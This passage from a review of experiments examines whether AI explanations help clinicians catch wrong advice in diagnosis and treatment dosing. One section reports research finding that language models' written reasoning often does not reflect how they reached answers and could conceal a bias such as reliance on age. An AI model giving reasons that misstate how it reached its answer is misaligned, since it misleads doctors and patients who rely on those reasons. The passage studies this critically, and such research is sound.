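This evidence is weak, though. Physicians were already right about nine times in ten on most of the easier cases, so no explanation could have helped them much. Both teams also took their X-rays from the same earlier experiment, so the two results may partly reflect the same few images. The pattern also appears only when the advice was correct. The Johns Hopkins team collected just 58 answers to the rib fracture case with wrong advice, far too few to show whether marked regions increase overreliance on hard cases.

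Telling a melanoma from a mole is more often hard in the other way, because two careful dermatologists can look at the same features and disagree. In the eye-tracking experiment, Chanda and colleagues measured this difficulty with entropy, which is highest when opinion is evenly split. If a share p of dermatologists diagnose melanoma, then

difficulty = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An image that everyone judges the same way scores 0, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and an even split scores 1.

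Chanda and colleagues compared these scores with the number of times dermatologists' eyes came to rest on a point, a sign of mental effort. With predictions alone, dermatologists looked slightly more at difficult images (correlation 0.14). With explanations, the correlation disappeared in the combined data but was still 0.13 in each of the two groups analyzed separately, so it is unclear whether explanations changed anything. Because the analysis concerns effort rather than accuracy, it also doesn't show whether the 2.8-point gain came from easy images, as the biography experiment would suggest, or from difficult ones.

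The eye tracking gives a rough idea of how much effort checking takes. When dermatologists agreed with the model, their eyes rested on an average of 14.2 points with predictions and 16.7 with explanations. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Dermatologists therefore put more effort into cases where they and the model disagreed, as a person verifying advice should. The explanations did not reduce the amount of looking they did, whereas a highlighted route in a maze helps by doing so.

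The other experiments did not test whether the benefit grew with the difficulty of the case. Jabbour and colleagues varied the model's quality, not the difficulty of the cases. Ewals and colleagues chose scans with a mix of obvious and hidden nodules, but seven scans are too few for a comparison. The neurosurgeons' average scores do not show which tumors the heat map helped with.

### Whether experts benefited less

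If an explanation helps by doing work that users find hard, specialists should gain less from it. Gaube and colleagues' results suggest this, since the arrows brought internal and emergency physicians close to radiologists' level. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the gains differ significantly. They differed by only about two points, and the main analysis did not test whether the arrows' effect depended on specialty. Radiologists also had less room to improve.

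In the earlier melanoma experiment, by contrast, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2, p = 0.03). Those who rarely used dermoscopy had been the most accurate group with predictions alone, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. In the eye-tracking experiment, experience made no significant difference (correlation −0.08, p = 0.55). Chanda and colleagues point out that this experiment measured experience by years as a dermatologist rather than by how often someone used dermoscopy.

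Differences in the kind of explanation may account for some of this disagreement. An arrow helps a physician find an abnormality that most physicians would recognize once they saw it. A label such as "gray patterns" is useful only to someone who can judge whether the patterns are there and what they mean. Novices may be unable to check such a label and may find it confusing. Similarly, the laypeople in Wang and Yin's study made better use of feature contributions when they knew something about the topic.

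The Johns Hopkins experiment suggests that expertise also changes how people respond to a model's confidence. The screen showed the model's confidence, which ranged from 65% to 94%. When the model's advice was correct, radiologists did better with marked regions than with example images only if the confidence was below 80%, while the other physicians did so only if it was 80% or higher.

The team interprets this to mean that nonradiologists were especially swayed by a marked region when the AI seemed sure, while radiologists were especially skeptical of an example image when the AI seemed unsure. The images may also have contributed, because the team drew looser boxes and chose subtler examples when confidence was low. A radiologist can find a fracture inside a loose box but may not accept a subtle example from another patient as evidence. A less experienced reader may need a tight box to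 see the fracture at all. The team assigned the confidence figures at random, so a low figure did not mean that the case was hard. The result therefore can't show whether radiologists gain more from marked regions on difficult X-rays.

Nicolson and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they examined, including age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI, predicted who gained from explanations. With ten participants, though, the study could have detected only a strong relationship. The participants who improved were mostly those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped (correlation with the change in error −0.74, p = 0.014), but a hospital could not use those opinions to decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

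## Experiments on choosing treatments and doses

Treatments are harder to judge than diagnoses. Researchers can usually say whether a diagnosis was right, since a rib on an X-ray, for example, is either broken or not. But suppose the woman with sepsis still has low blood pressure after her first antibiotics. Her doctor can give more intravenous fluid, start a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), or do both. Very high or very low doses of either can kill her, but several plans between those extremes may be defensible.

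### Deciding which advice is wrong

Doctors who have the same facts often choose different treatments. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the same six simulated patients. The doses varied widely before the doctors saw any advice. In real care, the outcome may not show who was right, partly because doctors adjust treatment as they go, which makes it hard to attribute the outcome to a single dose.

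To measure overreliance, researchers have to decide which advice is wrong. They can ask a panel of experts, but then they are measuring whether clinicians agree with the panel. They can use a guideline, but sepsis treatment guidelines leave room for individual differences, as Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. Departing from the guideline may also be justified if the model was built to improve on current practice. Researchers can instead set a safety limit and count only extreme doses as wrong. Few doctors would dispute that definition, but it leaves out moderately bad advice, which is harder to spot. Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring only how much the advice changes what doctors prescribe.

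### Prescribing for sepsis with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how AI advice changed the doses that 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis in Boston. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends the doses of fluid and vasopressor that it estimates give each group the best chance of survival.

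Each doctor prescribed both drugs for 16 patients, the first four as practice. For the other twelve, the doctor worked under four conditions, each with different patients:

- no advice
- a graph of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the AI's recommended doses
- the AI's recommended doses with an explanation, which listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to the group

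Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so Nagendran and colleagues could compare the doctors' doses. The table shows how far the average dose differed from the dose doctors chose without advice.

| Information shown | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | p | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
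| AI advice | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation added no further change. A small effect of the explanation remains possible, because the published tests compare each condition with no advice and don't directly compare advice with and without an explanation. Doctors took an average of 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so if they checked the explanation at all, they did so quickly.

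To explain this result, Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or that such a basic explanation may not have been persuasive. Some participants commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. The explanation also showed only why the AI had put the patient in a particular group, not why patients in that group should get a particular dose, so a doctor could agree with all five items and still have no way to check the recommendation.

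Doctors did not find the explanations very useful, rating them on average 2.22 (doctors in training) and 1.97 (senior doctors) on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither these ratings nor a doctor's general attitude to AI predicted how closely the doctor followed the explained advice. A hospital would therefore learn little about which explanations affect prescribing by asking its doctors which ones they find useful.

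Clinical explanations may make clinicians more willing to accept advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is good. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with SHAP values, a common measure of how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

### Safe and unsafe doses

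In the experiment by Festor and colleagues, 38 doctors worked in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, they did an examination and prescribed doses of both drugs for the next hour. A large screen then showed them an AI recommendation and four explanations, and they could change their doses. The explanations covered how much better the AI rated its doses than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the most important features, and the past cases that had influenced the AI most.

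The researchers wrote the advice themselves. It was safe for four patients and unsafe for two, for whom it recommended a dose that was far too high or far too low. In a pilot test, other doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

Festor and colleagues asked doctors whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, which were extreme errors, and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for a second opinion also count as catching the error.

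To find out whether the explanations had helped, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed the eye movements of the 19 participants whose tracking glasses had worked, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The participants' eyes fixed on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Fixations on an explanation averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that the study was too small to distinguish from chance. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

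The doctors had just chosen their own doses, so they may have seen that the advice was extreme by comparing it with those. An explanation adds little when an error is that obvious. It could matter more when a dose is only moderately too high, but the experiment included no such advice.

The results also don't show that explanations are useless against unsafe advice. Every participant saw explanations, so there was no prediction-only control. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have detected the error by studying them. If a real model recommended a dangerous dose, its explanation might include a reason that a doctor would recognize as wrong.

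The experiment also shows a weakness in the weight of advice, which measures how far a doctor moves from their initial dose toward the recommended one, as a share of the distance between them. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and only 0.01 after safe advice, because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had chosen. Moving a fifth of the way toward an extreme dose may therefore cause harm, even though the same share makes little difference to the patient when the recommended dose is reasonable.

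### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) used an expert panel to define wrong advice. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. The most common rating became the drug's score for that patient. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Guidelines also advise against preferring venlafaxine for such patients.

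The participants were 220 clinicians in the United States, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose a drug in five cases without advice and twelve with it. The recommendation was right in eight of the twelve and wrong in four. It came with one of the following:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation
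- prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favoring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

Without advice, clinicians scored an average of 0.357. The table shows their scores with advice.

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299, significantly below the score without advice. Right advice raised it to 0.384, but that increase could be due to chance. The average across all twelve cases was 0.356, almost exactly what clinicians had scored alone. They would have scored 0.667 by always choosing the recommended drug.

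The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues gives only weak evidence that listing features increases overreliance, and equally weak evidence that prescribing rules reduce it. Clinicians scored 0.262 when wrong advice came with a list of features and 0.298 when the same kind of wrong advice had no explanation, a difference that was not significant. The paper emphasizes that clinicians did significantly worse with wrong advice and a list of features than with no advice (p = 0.004), but most of that drop comes from the wrong advice itself.

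If both differences were real, they would fit the argument about verification. A clinician can compare a recommended drug with a rule about insomnia, but a list of features shows only what the model used. Each clinician in this experiment saw only one wrong recommendation with each type of explanation, but a larger experiment could test this.

The panel is another source of uncertainty. Without advice, experienced psychiatrists scored 0.357, which means they often chose drugs that the panel considered only fair or poor. They may have chosen badly, or the panel's preferences may not be widely shared. The panel's five specialists all came from the northeastern United States. A clinician who rejected the panel's favorite drug for a good reason would count as underrelying on the advice.

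### Accepting part of the advice

Doctors can usually only accept or reject a diagnosis, but they can follow one part of a treatment plan and ignore the rest. To study how this happens, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis. The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had trained on newer records. They chose cases where the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done, without trying to define a right answer, and recorded whether participants would increase, reduce or leave unchanged each of two treatments.

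Participants treated the first patient without advice and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the features that had led the model to group the patient with others. For the fourth, the chart instead showed the model's score for each of five possible treatments and how often clinicians had chosen it.

About 42% of decisions matched the AI's advice on both treatments, regardless of how the advice was presented. Without advice, 33% would have matched. But participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the feature chart than when they saw only the text. Part of that increase may have come from participants getting used to the system, since they all saw the conditions in the same order. With only 24 decisions in each condition, the study could also have missed a considerable effect on agreement.

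The recordings show much more variety than the agreement rate does. Seven clinicians never let the advice affect their decisions. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The largest group, twelve clinicians, accepted some parts of the advice and rejected, changed or delayed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One clinician accepted a small dose of vasopressor in principle but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another agreed with the overall plan and was glad to let the AI suggest the exact amount of fluid.

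*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, a study of radiotherapy planning, similarly reports that some clinicians disregarded AI advice out of skepticism, while others weighed it case by case and adjusted their plans when they thought the patient would benefit.

Partial acceptance can be sensible, but it is hard to evaluate. Suppose the AI recommends less fluid together with a vasopressor. A doctor reduces the fluid but holds off on the vasopressor, and the patient's blood pressure stays low. This may be worse than following all of the advice or none of it, because the model recommended the two changes as a pair. Delays also complicate evaluation. If researchers look only at the first hour, they will count a doctor who starts the vasopressor two hours later as rejecting the advice.

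The explanations sometimes affected these negotiations. One clinician gave up a plan to restart vasopressors after the chart of alternatives showed that few other clinicians would have done so. Another rejected the AI's advice because the feature chart did not explain why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, should favor fluids over vasopressors. The objection was fair because the chart explained only how the model had grouped the patient.

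Comparing several treatments resembles Fok and Weld's proposal to show the routes to all three exits of a maze. But the chart gave a score for each treatment without the evidence behind it, so clinicians could see which treatment the model ranked highest but could not check whether it was right. Participants also rated cases with the chart 1.08 points more difficult than cases without AI, on a seven-point scale. The argument about effort is that an explanation helps by making advice easier to check, but these explanations seem to have given clinicians more to think about.

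Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, for example from an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. One said this was how to settle a disagreement with the AI over the amount of fluid. These tests provide new evidence about the patient, which an explanation of the model's calculation can't do.

### Adjusting insulin

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tried to make explanations fit what doctors already know. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Specialists found that some of its early explanations contradicted medical knowledge, such as a rise in blood sugar counting as a reason for less insulin. The researchers then constrained the explanation method to prevent such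 contradictions. This makes the explanations look more sensible to doctors, but it could also hide a mistake if the model really does treat a rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin.

In a study by He and colleagues, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patient records, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and an explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The researchers measured error as the distance between each clinician's dose and the one recommended by a panel of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the model's dose, and 0.89 with the model's dose and explanation.

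The improvement from the first round to the last was significant, but neither step was significant by itself. He and colleagues nonetheless conclude that plain advice contributed little and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. The averages don't support that contrast, since the recommended dose reduced the error by 0.13 units and the explanation reduced it by another 0.12, equivalent to one dose in eight moving a full unit closer to the panel's. Some of the second reduction may come from practice, because the explanations always came last.

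Confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with the explanation. The four more experienced clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Even 40 records per person can't make up for having only eight people. Suppose the explanations had no effect, so that each clinician was equally likely to get better or worse. The chance that all eight would change in the same direction is

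2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.8%

If each clinician were equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance that at least seven of the eight would change in the same direction would be about 7%. A test that counts how many clinicians improved would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level only if all eight changed in the same direction. For the four junior clinicians alone, the chance that all would change in the same direction is 12.5%, so even unanimous improvement would not be significant. A study of this size can reveal a large effect that nearly everyone shares and help researchers choose what to test next, but it can't reliably show whether junior clinicians in general benefit more than senior ones, as He and colleagues suggest.

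The researchers also gave the clinicians deliberately faulty explanations in ten cases, without telling them. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that the clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations, not just their presence. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who gave the same dose but felt less sure, which is a reasonable response to a bad explanation, would also appear to benefit less.

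### Influence on a dose and the quality of the decision

A change in dose shows that the advice had some influence, but, like a high weight of advice, it is good only if the advice was good. Explanations can also make decisions better or worse without changing the average influence of advice. Suppose that without explanations, doctors move 40 mL per hour toward every recommended dose. With explanations, they move 60 toward good recommendations and 20 toward bad ones. If half of the recommendations are good, the average change is 40 in both cases, even though the explanations have made doctors much better at telling good advice from bad. The average would also be 40 if doctors with explanations moved 20 toward good recommendations and 60 toward bad ones. Nagendran and colleagues found that explanations did not increase the influence of advice on sepsis treatment, but the explanations could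 still have improved or worsened the decisions.

Comparing doses with an expert panel's removes some of this ambiguity, but it favors advice that resembles current practice. If a model recommended a better dose than specialists normally give, doctors who followed it would appear to make more errors. Festor and colleagues point out that a model built to improve on standard care will sometimes recommend something unusual, and doctors then have to distinguish a new insight from a dangerous mistake.

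Patients' outcomes would be a better test. They are easier to study for insulin than for sepsis treatment, because a nurse can measure blood sugar a few hours after the dose. The comparison by He and colleagues used past records, so no patient received the doses that the eight clinicians chose.

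## Written reasons and citations from language models

Language models can give doctors reasons in ordinary clinical prose. For the woman with sepsis, a language model might write that dehydration could explain her high lactate but not her fever, so she should get antibiotics. Her doctor can check each statement against the chart or medical knowledge, and judge whether the conclusion follows. A list of feature contributions gives the doctor less to check, because it shows which measurements raised the estimate but not why they should raise it.

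Doctors can also ask a language model questions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 US physicians decide how to manage a patient with chest pain, before and after getting help from GPT-4. Some used the chat to check their own beliefs, such as whether a certain drug was unsafe for the patient. Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points, but no group saw the recommendations without the accompanying text, so the effect of the reasons is unknown.

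One advantage of feature contributions is that software calculates them from the model's behavior. Written reasons are just more text from the model, and nothing guarantees that they match the process that produced the answer.

### Whether the reasons produced the answer

Even for a simple sum, a language model's explanation of its answer can differ from how it computed it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe research that traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

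Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for the same mismatch in answers to 30 questions from medical licensing exams. Each question described a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's vital signs, and recorded how much the model's answers changed over 50 attempts. They also counted how often the model's explanations gave that fact as a reason. Their score is

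faithfulness = correlation between each fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it

A score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their real influence, and 0 means there is no relationship. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the three models, but even the top of each estimate's range is well below 1.

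One question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted she was fat and refused hospital meals. The fact that most influenced Claude's choice of long-term treatment was that she was alert and oriented when she arrived. Its explanations never mentioned this, and almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less effect. A doctor could have confirmed everything in the explanation without learning which fact had most influenced the answer.

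*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 language models on medical exam questions, examining their chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before answering. In one test, the researchers changed a clinically important detail in the question, such as the patient's age or whether a symptom was present. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", a small Llama model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

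This was typical of the 11 models with readable reasoning, where 72.9% of such changes affected neither the written steps nor the answer. The steps mentioned the change and the answer also changed in only 2.9% of cases. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of cases. But reasoning based on the patient's details should at least have mentioned the new ones.

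Xu and colleagues also damaged the written steps, for example by deleting one or replacing a decisive word, and had the models continue from there. For 11 of the 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't make the models more accurate than asking for the answer alone.

These results show that the written steps rarely determined the answer on these questions. They may be weaker evidence about harder cases, because exam questions are short and public, and a model that can answer one immediately does not need the steps. Most of the models were also small. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning only that it did not determine the answer, and they accept that such reasoning could still help a reader check the answer.

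Fok and Weld argue that explanations help by letting people verify an answer. If they are right, a sound argument about the patient is useful even if the model reached its answer some other way. For example, a doctor who reads that dehydration doesn't explain a fever can use that fact to check the model's answer.

A doctor can't rely on a language model's written reasons to reveal that the model used something it shouldn't have. One of the biased models in Jabbour's experiment predicted pneumonia because patients were old. A list of its features would have shown age at the top, but a language model with the same bias could write a paragraph about a shadow in the lower lung and never mention age. Developers of medical AI often overlook this problem. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning treated it as a way to see how the model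 works.

### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether written reasons help doctors. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients, each from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a series of published image puzzles. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

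The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One had no AI advice. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis, with at most a brief rationale
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons

The table compares the three formats. Accuracy is relative to the group without advice, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The last two columns give ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported some of these rates separately for cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

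| Format | Model's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those given a single diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than those given a list (p = 0.004). Few experiments with clinicians have found a larger benefit from adding an explanation.

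Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasons helped radiologists notice when the model was wrong. The rates in the table support this only when the reasons are compared with the list. Compared with a single diagnosis, the reasons seem to have reduced underreliance and left overreliance about the same, since radiologists followed right advice somewhat more often and wrong advice about as often. Each rate for wrong advice comes from only a handful of cases, and the cases the model got wrong differed somewhat between formats. Radiologists also did not give a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so some who matched a wrong diagnosis may have made the same mistake independently.

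The single-diagnosis output averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step output, and sometimes included a brief rationale or a restatement of the case. It therefore wasn't quite a prediction-only control. If the added text helped, the experiment underestimates the benefit of written reasons.

### Better reasons or better answers

The main difficulty is that the two groups got different advice. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its diagnosis, and here the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore have come from the one additional correct diagnosis.

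A rough calculation shows how much of the 7.2-point difference could come from one more right answer by the model. Radiologists who saw right advice with step-by-step reasons gave the right diagnosis at least 91% of the time. With wrong advice, about 30% followed it, so at most 70% could have been right. One more right answer from the model would then raise accuracy on that case by roughly 21 to 91 points, or about 1 to 4.5 points averaged over 20 cases. That leaves between 2.7 and 6.2 points for the reasons themselves. The confidence interval for the 7.2 points starts at 0.3, so it would include zero if even one point were subtracted.

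Spitzer and colleagues tried to deal with this problem in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasons still beat a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). When they instead kept only the cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the step-by-step reasons had no significant effect.

The second comparison is fairer but much weaker. It drops the cases on which the formats differed, and the percentages that Spitzer and colleagues report are consistent with only eight cases remaining. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these cases with step-by-step reasons and 95.8% with lists, so there was little room for one format to beat another. A better experiment would generate the step-by-step output once, then show one group all of it and another group only its final diagnosis.

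The advantage over a single diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level once Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience. Each of these two groups had only 23 or 24 people, so a few strong radiologists could have made a considerable difference.

### Why the lists did not help

When the first diagnosis on the list of five was wrong, most radiologists gave it anyway. The list should have suited them, because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Fok and Weld's conjecture about the maze with three exits also suggests that people choose better when they can compare alternatives.

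Part of the reason is that the model's first choice was right less often in this format. But in three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, where radiologists could have found it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which makes people less likely to think of diagnoses that aren't on it. This could explain errors in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but not in the three where it was second.

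The lists also differed from Fok and Weld's proposal because their options were harder to compare. In the maze, a person can measure the three routes and see which is shortest. A short justification for each diagnosis shows why it is possible but gives the radiologist little help in choosing between the diagnoses, so the order of the list was the easiest guide. Sivaraman and colleagues' chart of alternative sepsis treatments had a similar weakness.

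### Case difficulty and expertise

Spitzer and colleagues divided the 20 cases into an easier and a harder half, according to how well radiologists did without advice. They report that step-by-step reasons tended to do best in both halves. They did not test whether the benefit was larger for the harder cases, so the experiment is not evidence for or against the idea that explanations help more when the task is hard.

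Splitting cases by accuracy would also mix task complexity with decision difficulty. Some cases may have been hard because the disease was rare, and a radiologist who has forgotten it may recognize it as soon as the model names it. Others may have been hard because the images fit several diseases equally well.

Radiologists judging cases in their own field also seem to have benefited. Their accuracy was 13.0 points higher with step-by-step reasons than without advice, and 7.9 points higher with a single diagnosis. The difference between the two formats, about five points, is not much smaller than for the whole sample.

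### Answers with citations

A citation gives the doctor evidence from outside the model, unlike the model's own reasoning. Chanda and colleagues tested their retrieval system with 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about dermatology. The physicians first answered alone. They then rated whether each passage the system cited supported the system's answer, after which they could change their own answers.

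Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. On Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, they corrected 64.3% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, and kept 64.6% of their right first answers when it was wrong.

Those averages hide a large difference between answers that seemed well supported and answers that did not.

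| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Right first answers kept after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the system's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65.2%) when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 (8.0%) when none did. After right advice, they changed their answers in 76.9% of cases with apparent support and 34.0% without it. Apparent support was therefore associated with more acceptance of all advice, but also with a poorer ability to tell right advice from wrong. The gap between how often physicians changed their answers after right and wrong advice was about 12 percentage points with apparent support, compared with 26 without it.

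A passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it covers the right subject without answering the question. For example, a guideline might confirm that a drug treats rosacea without showing that it is the best choice for this patient's type. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should distinguish between sources that establish an answer and sources that only match its topic.

The physicians did have some reason to trust well-cited answers. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both. The system was right in 121 of the 144 cases (84%) where a citation seemed to support its answer, and in 50 of the other 75 (67%). Always following the system would have produced the right answer in 171 of the 219 cases, whereas the physicians were right in 141. They made more errors by rejecting right advice (61 cases) than by accepting wrong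 advice (17 cases), although a single wrong treatment may do more harm than several missed improvements.

The experiment also doesn't show that the citations caused the difference. Chanda and colleagues had physicians judge for themselves whether a passage supported the system's answer, after seeing that answer, instead of randomly assigning supportive and unsupportive passages. Physicians who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely than those who were certain to find both the new answer and its citation convincing. No group saw the answers without citations, so some of the 11.8-point gain may have come from a second look at the question.

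Physicians may check citations less at work than they did in the experiment, where they had to rate every passage before they could continue and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that fewer than 1% of people who see an AI summary in Google's search results click through to its sources. A doctor who never opens the source learns from the citation only that a source exists. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had chosen them at random.

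### Whether fluent reasons make doctors defer

Lack and colleagues argue that software should generally not show users a language model's reasoning. Text that reads like careful thought makes the system seem able to understand the problem. People defer to it when they also believe that it knows more than they do, and the reputation of computers for precision encourages that belief. A doctor may then treat the written reasons as an expert's judgment and stop weighing the evidence. In an earlier study that Lack and colleagues describe, some participants saw explanations that contradicted medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

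This argument is based on reasoning about how people think rather than on an experiment, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasons did not noticeably increase how often radiologists followed wrong advice. Lack and colleagues cite a study of skin diagnosis in which explanations made laypeople more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians were better at resisting it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent text makes people accept more wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

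Wrong suggestions can badly mislead doctors even without written reasons. The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested scores they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced group fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training might help doctors resist wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.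 Half the physicians were offered its normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, the average loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, unless the errors also made physicians doubt the good advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

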